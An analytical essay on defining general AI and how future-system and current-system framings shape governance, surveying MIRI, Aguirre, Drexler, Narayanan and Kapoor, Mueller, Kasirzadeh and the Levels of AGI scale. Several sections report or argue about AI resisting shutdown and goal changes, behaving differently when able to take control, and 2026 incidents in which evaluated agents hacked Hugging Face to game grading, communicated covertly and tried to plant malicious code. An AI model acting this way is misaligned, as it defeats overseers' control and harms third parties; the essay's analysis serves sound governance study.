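# General AI as a Future System and as Today's Generative Models: Two Framings and Their Effect on Governance

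## Terms for general AI, present and future

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task, unlike software for a single job such as playing chess or ranking search results. People who write about its governance (the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use it) have different systems in mind. Some start from a system that does not exist yet, that could do nearly anything a person can do and would act largely on its own. Others start from the models behind ChatGPT and similar products, and from how those products already affect their users. Each starting point often goes together with particular worries and remedies, but it is much less clear whether it causes them.

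The vocabulary complicates the debate. In *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, Maas (2023) counted 69 terms for advanced AI and 101 definitions of them. Writers use many of the terms interchangeably, and most of the debate uses about ten of them.

### Models, systems and generative AI

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Nearly all the models relevant here are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train these networks. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens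 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

A system is the product a user interacts with. It combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface, content filters and web access. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The distinction matters because a rule about models applies to the company that trained the model, while a rule about systems can also apply to a company that deploys it in a hospital.

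Generative AI is AI that produces new content, such as text, images or audio, from patterns it has learned in existing data. The term has no single inventor. It grew out of "generative model", an older expression in statistics, and entered everyday speech after image generators and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It describes what a system produces and doesn't indicate how wide a range of tasks the system can perform. A model that only composes music is generative but narrow. Bengio and colleagues, however, count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks.

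### Foundation models, general-purpose AI and frontier AI

In August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by a large group at Stanford (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The paper cites two developments. A few models, such as Google's BERT, had become the base for almost all leading language software, so any flaw in the base passed to everything built on it. Models had also begun to show abilities that nobody had trained them for. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a written description alone.

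The group considered "general-purpose model" but dropped it because it did not capture the models' "unfinished character and the need for adaptation". They also said that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about the impact of a model that others might adapt in unforeseen ways, and this remains a difficulty in the field.

Although the term "general-purpose AI" was rejected, it became a central category in the European Union's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues also use it for everything their assessment covers, which is AI that can perform many kinds of tasks instead of being built for one.

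The term "frontier AI" entered policy debate in July 2023 with a paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applies the term to very advanced foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities", grave enough to put public safety at serious risk. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon and evading human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models on the market in 2023 had such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might, since nobody could predict when the capabilities would arrive. The term therefore covers both an actual product and a possible future property of that product. They excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because they thought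 more targeted rules suited those better.

Within months the British government had built its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park around the term, and its meaning had already split. Maas found three versions in use:

- a compute threshold, a cut-off set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, for example 10²⁶;
- a comparison with other models, so that "frontier" means at or beyond the best existing ones;
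- a list of dangerous capabilities, as in Anderljung's paper.

These definitions cover different models. Under the comparative version, a model can drop out of the category because a competitor has overtaken it, even though the model is no less dangerous than before.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file store or other agents. Computer scientists have spoken of agents for decades, but developers now build them by wrapping a generative model in software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, remember and act with little or no human oversight.

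### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each destabilise relations between armed states, and would do so faster in combination. He defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He was concerned that a war machine without people in it does not tire, slack off or refuse. The same paper proposed governing these future technologies through treaties, mutual monitoring and a ban on weapons in orbit.

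The term's first use went almost unnoticed, and it was later invented again. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". "Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, but it implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether programs have minds. The book and a conference series that began in 2006 spread the term.

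In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as an attempt to draw the field back from its narrow focus on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" for researchers with more limited aims.

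The meaning of AGI has also changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to have trouble with doorknobs, and by Mitchell's account AGI gradually lost its physical requirements and came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Maas lists nineteen definitions of AGI by task performance and three more by economic effect.

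Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, partly to avoid this sort of dispute. It means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, however the AI works internally. Later writers loosened the definition, and one much broader version covers any AI that could change most important aspects of life in a practically irreversible way.

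In discussions of AI, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern term its usual meaning in the late 1990s and in a 2014 book.

### Four families of definition

Maas distinguishes three purposes for defining advanced AI rather than looking for the correct definition. Researchers who want to build the technology need to agree on their goal and the steps towards it. Those who want to study its effects need to consider it together with the people and institutions around it. Regulators need a definition precise enough that a company can tell in advance whether a rule applies to it.

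He then sorts the terms into four families by the feature that each definition picks out.

| Family | Terms for future systems | Terms that fit existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is | AGI, strong AI, superintelligence | Foundation model, general-purpose AI system |
| How people build it | Seed AI (a program that improves itself), whole-brain emulation | Frontier model, by training compute |
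| What it does to society | Transformative AI, AGI in OpenAI's sense | General-purpose technology, comparable to electricity |
| Which critical or dangerous capabilities it has | Rogue AI, prepotent AI (unstoppable once deployed) | High-risk AI system, as in EU law |

Most of the families include terms for both present and future systems. The first contains "foundation model" and "superintelligence" because both describe a kind of system, though only foundation models are available today. The societal family is the most forward-looking, and most of the eleven technical routes in the second family lead to machines nobody has built. The fourth family is the most mixed. Its definitions depend on whether a model has a particular capability, such as designing pathogens or copying itself to other computers, and a model can acquire one without being general.

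Maas thinks the first two families of terms serve builders best. For study and regulation, he prefers terms based on societal effects and capabilities, because the legal concern is whether a system can do serious harm, not whether it has attained some complete form of intelligence. Where a regulator does want a term from the first family, he recommends "general-purpose AI system" or "foundation model". Both kinds of system already exist, and neither term implies a limit on what later versions can do. He still sees a use for "AGI", because several leading laboratories say they are trying to build it, and the public can hold them to account for that aim even if it doubts they will succeed. But the term can make the arrival of AGI sound certain, which shifts the discussion from whether to build it to how to cope with it.

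A badly chosen term can also make a law ineffective. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls kept losing their effect on what rivals could buy.

### Two framings and the range between them

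Framing an issue means choosing what to treat as its object and main features, which makes some problems and remedies easier to see than others. As an example, Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers favour comparisons with human performance. They suggested that the human comparison might steer policy towards future threats, but a difference in definitions does not by itself show a difference in laws.

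People who use the future-system framing work out what has to happen before AI more general and more autonomous than today's arrives. The current-system framing starts from AI already in use and looks at how it affects people now. These framings are two ends of a range. Anderljung and colleagues, who focus on the next generation of models, wrote that the risks of current systems need urgent attention and that frontier rules should complement work on those risks. Other writers see the two framings as competing, and argue that attention to future catastrophe draws attention or money away from present harms, which we may call the distraction argument.

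Generality, one of the two properties that place a system along the range, is the breadth of tasks and settings in which the system is competent. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, also requires the ability to apply what one has learned to situations quite unlike those one has seen, a condition that many definitions leave out. By that standard, he judged the language models of 2023 to be "closed-scope", meaning that they could do a wider range of tasks than any single person, but only kinds of task that already had examples on the internet. He concluded that they call for quite different policy from AGI. Competence can also be uneven across tasks, and researchers call capability jagged when a system does well at some hard tasks and fails at some easy ones.

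Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. A system can be general without being autonomous, as with a chatbot that can discuss any subject but does nothing until someone types. Autonomy matters most for loss of control, in which AI acts outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control.

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as AI that performs a variety of tasks. This definition includes no standard of performance, comparison with people or mention of autonomy, and ChatGPT met it on the day it was released. OpenAI's definition of AGI includes all three. The glossary in Bengio's report also defines AGI, as a "hypothetical" model or system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but this definition doesn't mention autonomy. Because the definitions differ, two people can agree about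 all the facts and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

That possibility has become less hypothetical. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, but that AI could not do mathematics that needs novel insight. By December 2026, agents built on generative models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but the change is still large. AI has also proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades, which makes Goertzel's closed scope harder to defend, though he could reply that the internet contains many proofs. The products studied under the current-system framing now have much of the generality and autonomy that used to distinguish the future system. This does not mean that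 they match people at almost all cognitive tasks, and their performance on long software tasks is not enough to show whether they will.

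## Arguments about what general AI will be and what policy follows

Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet, so people who want rules for one have to argue from premises. Such arguments provide limited evidence. They can show that a conclusion follows and identify the premise on which two people disagree, but the premise itself needs other support, such as experiments, history or the behaviour of existing systems. Six positions cover most of this debate. They differ mainly over three inferences: from generality to autonomy, from autonomy to unintended goals, and from capability to power.

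### The argument for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, has warned of extinction by superintelligence for more than two decades. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay by Rob Bensinger and colleagues, gives the argument in a form that one can take apart:

- AI can go far beyond human level, and progress will probably not pause there for long.
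- A system that can complete long and difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently.
- With present methods, developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend.
- A superintelligence with other goals would have reason to take the resources and control that people need to survive, and it would be able to.
- Therefore nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree on a way to do so without disaster.

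The argument assumes a system general enough to surpass people in science, economics and war. It also assumes that such a system gains autonomy as it becomes more competent, even if nobody decides to grant it.

MIRI cites evidence from games and hardware that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any record of human games, surpassed every human player in three days. As for hardware, a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes requires only connecting ten times as many chips.

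The premise about goals depends on a deliberately thin definition. For MIRI, a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it feels or wants anything. The chess program Stockfish qualifies because it always plays to win and finds another plan when a move blocks its current one. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long tasks in an unpredictable world needs the skill to get round obstacles and the tendency to keep going. An engineer who wants to change the system's goal is then an obstacle, and so is an off switch, even if the system has no survival instinct, because each makes the outcome less likely.

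Persistence in pursuing a goal would be welcome if developers could choose the goal. MIRI thinks they can't, because training rewards behaviour without determining what produces it. The essay compares this with evolution, which selected only for the spread of genes but produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes matched good nutrition until junk food existed. An AI might likewise acquire a goal that fits its training but departs from the developers' intention in new circumstances. Tests before release would not reliably reveal the mismatch, because a system under test has no real chance of taking control and might behave differently if it had one. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

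They therefore call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, governments would build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant chips, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown and how. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI, turned this into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. In the introduction, they note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and ask what governments should do even if that figure is right, so their argument does not depend on MIRI's own higher estimate.

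In a discussion of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter who shares much of MIRI's worry disputed the essay's claim that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The commenter listed chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming as exceptions, and a defender of the essay conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". The speed of this transition affects the essay's conclusion because a few years with AI roughly as good as people would give researchers systems to study, restrict and use for safety work. The commenter estimated that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

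Another defender replied by comparing the problem to a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, its keepers must at some point rely on lessons they learned while it was too weak to hurt them. If two dozen things change when it becomes dangerous, careful keepers might notice early signs of twelve and foresee six more, but they would still miss six. The critic accepted that conditions before and after that point differ, but pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The lessons fail only if the difference is of a particular kind, and the most worrying candidate is a system that behaves well only while it is weak.

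MIRI has shown that if anyone builds general AI, there will be a first critical attempt. For that attempt to fail by default, strong systems would also have to hide what weaker ones reveal, or differ from them in some other relevant way. Experiments on existing models can provide evidence about whether they do, but cannot settle the question.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint against the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for the same conclusion. (The three work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are not neutral.) The word "unfalsifiable" fits one part of the case. MIRI writes that nobody can fully test a theory of a superintelligence's behaviour without building one that has real opportunities to take over. Other parts can be tested. For example, if AI became very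 good at long projects but still gave up readily at obstacles, that would cast serious doubt on the premise about persistence.

MIRI has not softened its position in response to the events of 2026. Its updates cite a series of rogue AI incidents, along with calls for a possible slowdown from AI executives and more than a thousand employees. One memo argues that agents will soon be self-sufficient, so a government or company could no longer simply shut them down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a commercial obstacle to shutting models down. It says that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case and left the models running.

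### Autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also wants governments to prevent AGI and superintelligence, but his argument relies on fewer of MIRI's premises. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that people are effective because they combine all three, while software has so far lacked at least one. A system that lacks one can be extremely capable and still remain a tool, but a system with all three, at or above the level of the most capable people, could replace people wholesale, and nobody could control it. He concludes that governments should "close the gates" to such systems and support everything short of them, which he calls Tool AI.

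In this argument, autonomy and generality are separate, and developers can limit either one. A superhuman system could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. It could concentrate power in a handful of companies, or lead a state that feared a rival's decisive advantage to start a war.

Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would account for the computation they use to train and run models. Governments would set hard caps on both uses, enforced by law and by security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would be partly shielded from it. Regulation would become stricter as risk rises, and the most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built them.

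The compute caps fit the theory only loosely. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's capability and generality, but much of an agent's autonomy comes from scaffolding, which developers add later with little extra computation. The liability rule directly targets the combination of all three properties, though a court would have to decide how much autonomy counts as high. Aguirre also recommends combining tools into larger systems under human oversight. If that oversight lapsed, such a system could have all three properties even though no component did. His best answer is that each measure makes up for gaps in the others. A cap on running computation limits how fast even an unforeseen combination can act, and liability gives developers a reason to avoid building one.

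In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe existing systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Agents that complete a day's software work are hard to place in any of these categories. This doesn't defeat his argument, but a legislature that adopted his liability rule now would have to decide whether it covers products already on sale.

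*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that society would lose little by giving up generality. It calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, so an enormous model that only recommends videos is specialised. The boredom and ill health that narrow, repetitive work causes in human workers are not reasons to avoid specialised software.

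Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, is harder for El-Mhamdi and his co-authors to dismiss, and it offers one theoretical reason why a model trained on everything might beat a collection of specialists. Given noisy measurements of three or more unrelated quantities, estimating them jointly produces a smaller total squared error, on average, than estimating each from its own data. They reply that the result leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. When one model learns from every source, a malicious contributor to one source can corrupt the whole model, and private facts from separate sources become easier to connect. They point to the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email, in which the connections between services put many customers at risk at once. Their argument supports Aguirre's preference for limited tools on ordinary security grounds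 and doesn't depend on any premise about superintelligence.

MIRI and Aguirre both picture general capability inside one system. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might design a bridge, a second check the design and a third estimate its cost. Together, the services could do anything people want done, including the research needed to develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single agent rewriting itself. The collection as a whole would be general, and no service in it would need a long-term goal of its own. This favours policies that keep tasks bounded, separate the services that propose plans from those that check and execute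 them, and guard against misuse of powerful services.

Developers have since built a few very general models and turned them into agents, rather than building thousands of specialised services. This partly counts against Drexler's view. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted the pressure behind this in 2016, arguing that an agent that acts for itself will outcompete a tool that waits for a person to approve its advice. Drexler replied in a 2023 essay that a general model is still not a single agent. An organisation can run separate copies to propose, criticise and carry out a plan, each with a limited role. This is technically sound, but it makes safety depend on keeping the roles separate when merging them would save money.

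### Normal technology and specific uses

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology* by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to include technologies as consequential as electricity and the internet. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what it can change in the world. Better methods become powerful only after firms build products from them, people adopt the products, and institutions reorganise around them, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. They argue that in the meantime people can keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves through monitoring, limits on access and other methods familiar from engineering and security. They conclude that policy should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society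 can absorb shocks whose source it cannot predict.

The essay only partly fits the current-system framing. It describes AI "far more advanced than it is today" and discusses who will control it, although Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea. They allow for great generality and treat autonomy as something that organisations grant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their position and explains that they were shifting their focus from AI's present and near-term effects to the medium term.

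Their evidence is mostly historical, but some comes from AI itself. In remarks reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan cited figures from OpenAI's chief executive on the use of the company's reasoning models before GPT-5. On a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them, even though the models were readily available. The journalist Derek Thompson presents the obvious reply, which is that no earlier technology could improve itself. He gives the example of cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

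Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this, arguing that even self-improving AI would face external limits from laws, workplaces and access to physical things. In a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why he was not very worried about self-improvement. The condition is honest, but it concedes a good deal, because MIRI and its critics disagree about exactly whether a discontinuity is coming. A framework that is valid only if there is no discontinuity cannot be evidence that one won't happen.

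Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts governance and distracts policymakers. He says people who fear AGI commit three fallacies. They suppose that a machine's intelligence can be general without limit, although in his view machines are competent only at particular tasks. They attribute goals and a will to survive to things that people build and direct. And they assume that superior calculation brings unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. Without these assumptions, he argues, the claim of extinction risk fails, and each of AI's many uses is best governed by people who understand that use. Tess Malone's summary of the article for Georgia Tech gives two examples, doctors regulating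 medical AI and lawyers handling copyright.

Mueller's objection to generality is the weakest of the three. MIRI's argument requires only an intelligence that is better than people at enough things, not one without limits. Anyone who in 2025 treated hard mathematics as a sign that machines could never be general has since had to give up the example. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical colleagues once named two events that would make them panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems. Both have happened, and he complains that sceptics pick a new test each time, which he calls a "neverending shell game".

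This is a fair charge against anyone whose argument relied on a limit to capability. It is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose thesis allows capability to rise a long way. Mueller also still has his point about power, which no proof refutes.

### From generality to autonomy

Generality does not by definition require autonomy, as ordinary chatbots show. MIRI links the two because some of the tasks a general system could do require autonomy. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes running an engineering project for a year, then a system that can do almost all of them can plan, notice problems and keep working without instructions.

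A system general enough to carry out long tasks is able to act autonomously, but people still decide whether to let it. It may be able to run a building project, for example, while its owner still requires a signature before it orders steel. In practice, developers and customers grant the authority because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. Aguirre noted in 2025 that autonomy lagged behind other capabilities and that the largest companies were putting vast resources into closing the gap.

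The link between generality and autonomy is therefore mostly commercial, so law can weaken it. Strict liability for autonomous systems would make human approval cheaper by comparison. Drexler's separation of roles is a technical way to weaken the same link. If generality logically entailed autonomy, the only remedy left would be MIRI's, which is to stop building general systems.

### From autonomy to unintended goals

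Mueller thinks that talk of a machine's goals attributes human psychology to software. MIRI's definition avoids this, because Stockfish meets it and nobody supposes that Stockfish has desires. However, Stockfish also does nothing to prevent its user from switching it off, because its calculations cover only the board. A system can treat the off switch as an obstacle only if its goal concerns the wider world and its model of that world includes the system itself. General agents that work on real computers can meet this condition, but narrow programs do not.

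The incidents of 2026 are the first substantial evidence on this point from outside the laboratory. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the most prominent one. Hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In other cases, agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

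A system could have "goals of its own" in two senses, and the evidence is much stronger for the first. In the first sense, the system pursues something other than what its developers intended. The agents appear to have done this, since the developers wanted to measure skill and the agents targeted the grading instead. They also treated a security barrier as another obstacle to get around, as MIRI expects persistent systems to do. In the second sense, the system has a lasting aim that it carries from task to task and would defend against change. Trying to do well in one evaluation is no evidence of such an aim. MIRI's extinction argument depends on a lasting aim, but a system could seriously attack a company with only a misdirected one.

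Mueller could say that the fault lies in human instructions, because people chose the evaluation and built the agents. MIRI can accept all of this, since its complaint is that developers do not know how to specify or instil the right target. They still disagree about whether engineers can correct such faults one by one as they appear, or whether such faults will stop being visible in stronger systems.

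### From capability to power

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could, at minimum, do what a small nation of brilliant scientists could do if they worked around the clock and thought ten thousand times faster than people. They would do about two centuries of scientific work in a week. MIRI concedes that thinking is not the only thing that takes time. New technology also has to be tested, just as a shopping trip involves more than driving and would not be a hundred times shorter in a car that goes a hundred times faster.

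Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much depends on the concession. If *f* is the fraction of a project's time spent on experiments nobody can speed up, and *s* is the speed-up of everything else, the whole project runs faster by a factor of 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). When *s* is ten thousand, the project finishes just under ten times sooner if *f* is one tenth, and about 99 times sooner if *f* is one hundredth. MIRI replies that a fast thinker would reduce *f* itself. The builders of a space probe plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real test is so expensive, and a superintelligence could treat every project that way. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run quickly.

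Mathematics is a field in which *f* is close to zero. The proofs of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that AI capability need not stop at human level, but they are weak evidence about how quickly AI could develop a weapon or a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would add the time that institutions such as hospitals and courts need to reorganise, which is longer than a proof takes.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. Hacking is a real difficulty for this position. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no hospital or bank had to adopt anything first, because the victim was already connected to the internet. Slow diffusion limits what AI can do with people's cooperation, but it does little to slow an attack on existing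 systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan responded in an essay in September 2026. They call their view a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue intended objectives. A good reply based on their general approach is that an evaluation with a path to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation and stronger defences at the target are limits outside the model. This programme is sensible, but it moves control back into the developer's test environment, which weakens their advice to worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

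Mueller's preference for governing specific uses is also hard to apply to such a case, since an agent that breaks out of a test has no approved use and belongs to no sector. He could reply that breaking into computers is already a crime whatever the tool, and that security rules apply to every industry. Both are true, but a general rule about securing AI during development regulates the technology itself, which his approach was meant to make unnecessary.

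In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without becoming more powerful than the people and institutions around it. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do moderate damage. Together they weaken the institutions that would normally repair it, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Narrow systems could contribute as much as general ones, and none of these systems would need goals.

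If Kasirzadeh is right, present harms cannot be cleanly separated from future catastrophe, because some of them are its early stages. Work on disinformation or surveillance would then count as work on existential risk, and regulators would have to monitor how harms interact instead of assigning each one to a separate agency. Her argument needs evidence that the harms compound. Societies often absorb damage and adapt, and a long list of harms does not show that one makes another worse. Her best reply is that many of them damage the same few things, especially public trust and governments' capacity to correct mistakes. Researchers could at least study that mechanism in existing societies, whereas there is no superintelligence to study.

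### From assumptions to policies

Each of these arguments leads to its policy only with a further judgement about which error would be worse. MIRI holds that waiting for clearer evidence is probably not survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that drastic measures against superintelligence would worsen inequality and similar problems if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

A simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause extinction, and a halt would certainly prevent it. The halt is then worthwhile if extinction is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary halt, and most people would say it is. The conclusion is less certain if the halt might fail or might create new dangers by concentrating control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assign probabilities to their predictions, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy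 goal in itself. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan wrote of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

Opposed theories can also support the same measure. MIRI recommends its off switch partly for lesser emergencies, such as a flood of automated misinformation during an epidemic, or AI systems slowing the internet by getting stuck in loops with one another. Someone who expects AI to remain normal could support the switch as a form of resilience while opposing the ban that MIRI ultimately wants it for. The table therefore matches assumptions to the policies their proponents prefer, though the assumptions may allow others.

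| Position | Generality and autonomy | Route to serious harm | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Competence at long tasks brings both | A superintelligence with unintended goals overpowers people | Worldwide halt, with an off switch first |
| Aguirre | Separable, and dangerous when joined with high intelligence | People lose control or a few gain too much of it | Compute caps, strict liability, support for Tool AI |
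| Drexler | Many bounded services can be general without one autonomous agent | Misuse, or services that merge into unbounded agents | Bounded tasks and separate roles |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Generality can grow, while organisations decide on autonomy | Accidents, misuse and inequality as AI spreads | Resilience and less uncertainty |
| Mueller | No unlimited generality, and no goals except those people set | Harm in particular uses | Rules for each use |
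| Kasirzadeh | Neither is necessary | Present harms compound until institutions collapse | Joint oversight of present and catastrophic risks |

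## Scales and tests of generality and autonomy

Disagreements in this debate are often about degree. Aguirre would let developers build systems with any two of his three properties but not all three, so somebody has to decide when a system counts as autonomous or general. MIRI's argument depends on how well AI handles long tasks, and Mueller's depends on whether machines can be competent beyond particular tasks. Researchers have tried to make such claims checkable with scales, which define degrees of a property so that a judge can place each system, and with tests, which count how many set tasks a system completes.

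### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI before writing their own scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works. It should include the ability to learn new skills but leave out physical tasks. A system that could do a job should qualify even if nobody has deployed it, since the obstacles may be legal or commercial.

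Their scale grades performance in five levels and divides systems into narrow and general. (A further level, 0, covers tools without AI, such as calculators.)

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
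| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the best language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual questions, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". They thought that most earlier definitions of AGI matched the Competent level, and that OpenAI's definition better fitted the Exceptional level, which is two levels higher.

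The scale comes without a test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, and they hesitated to adopt even a rule such as 90%. They noted that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not general, whereas a pass always leaves other tasks untried. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the scale with stating exactly what role autonomy plays but finds no set procedure for choosing benchmarks or revising the levels. This leaves both to the laboratory that wrote the scale, which also builds some of the models it would be rating.

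Money can depend on whether a system counts as AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement that let Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. An expert panel would then have to verify the declaration, and to do so it would need the rules that Morris and colleagues left open.

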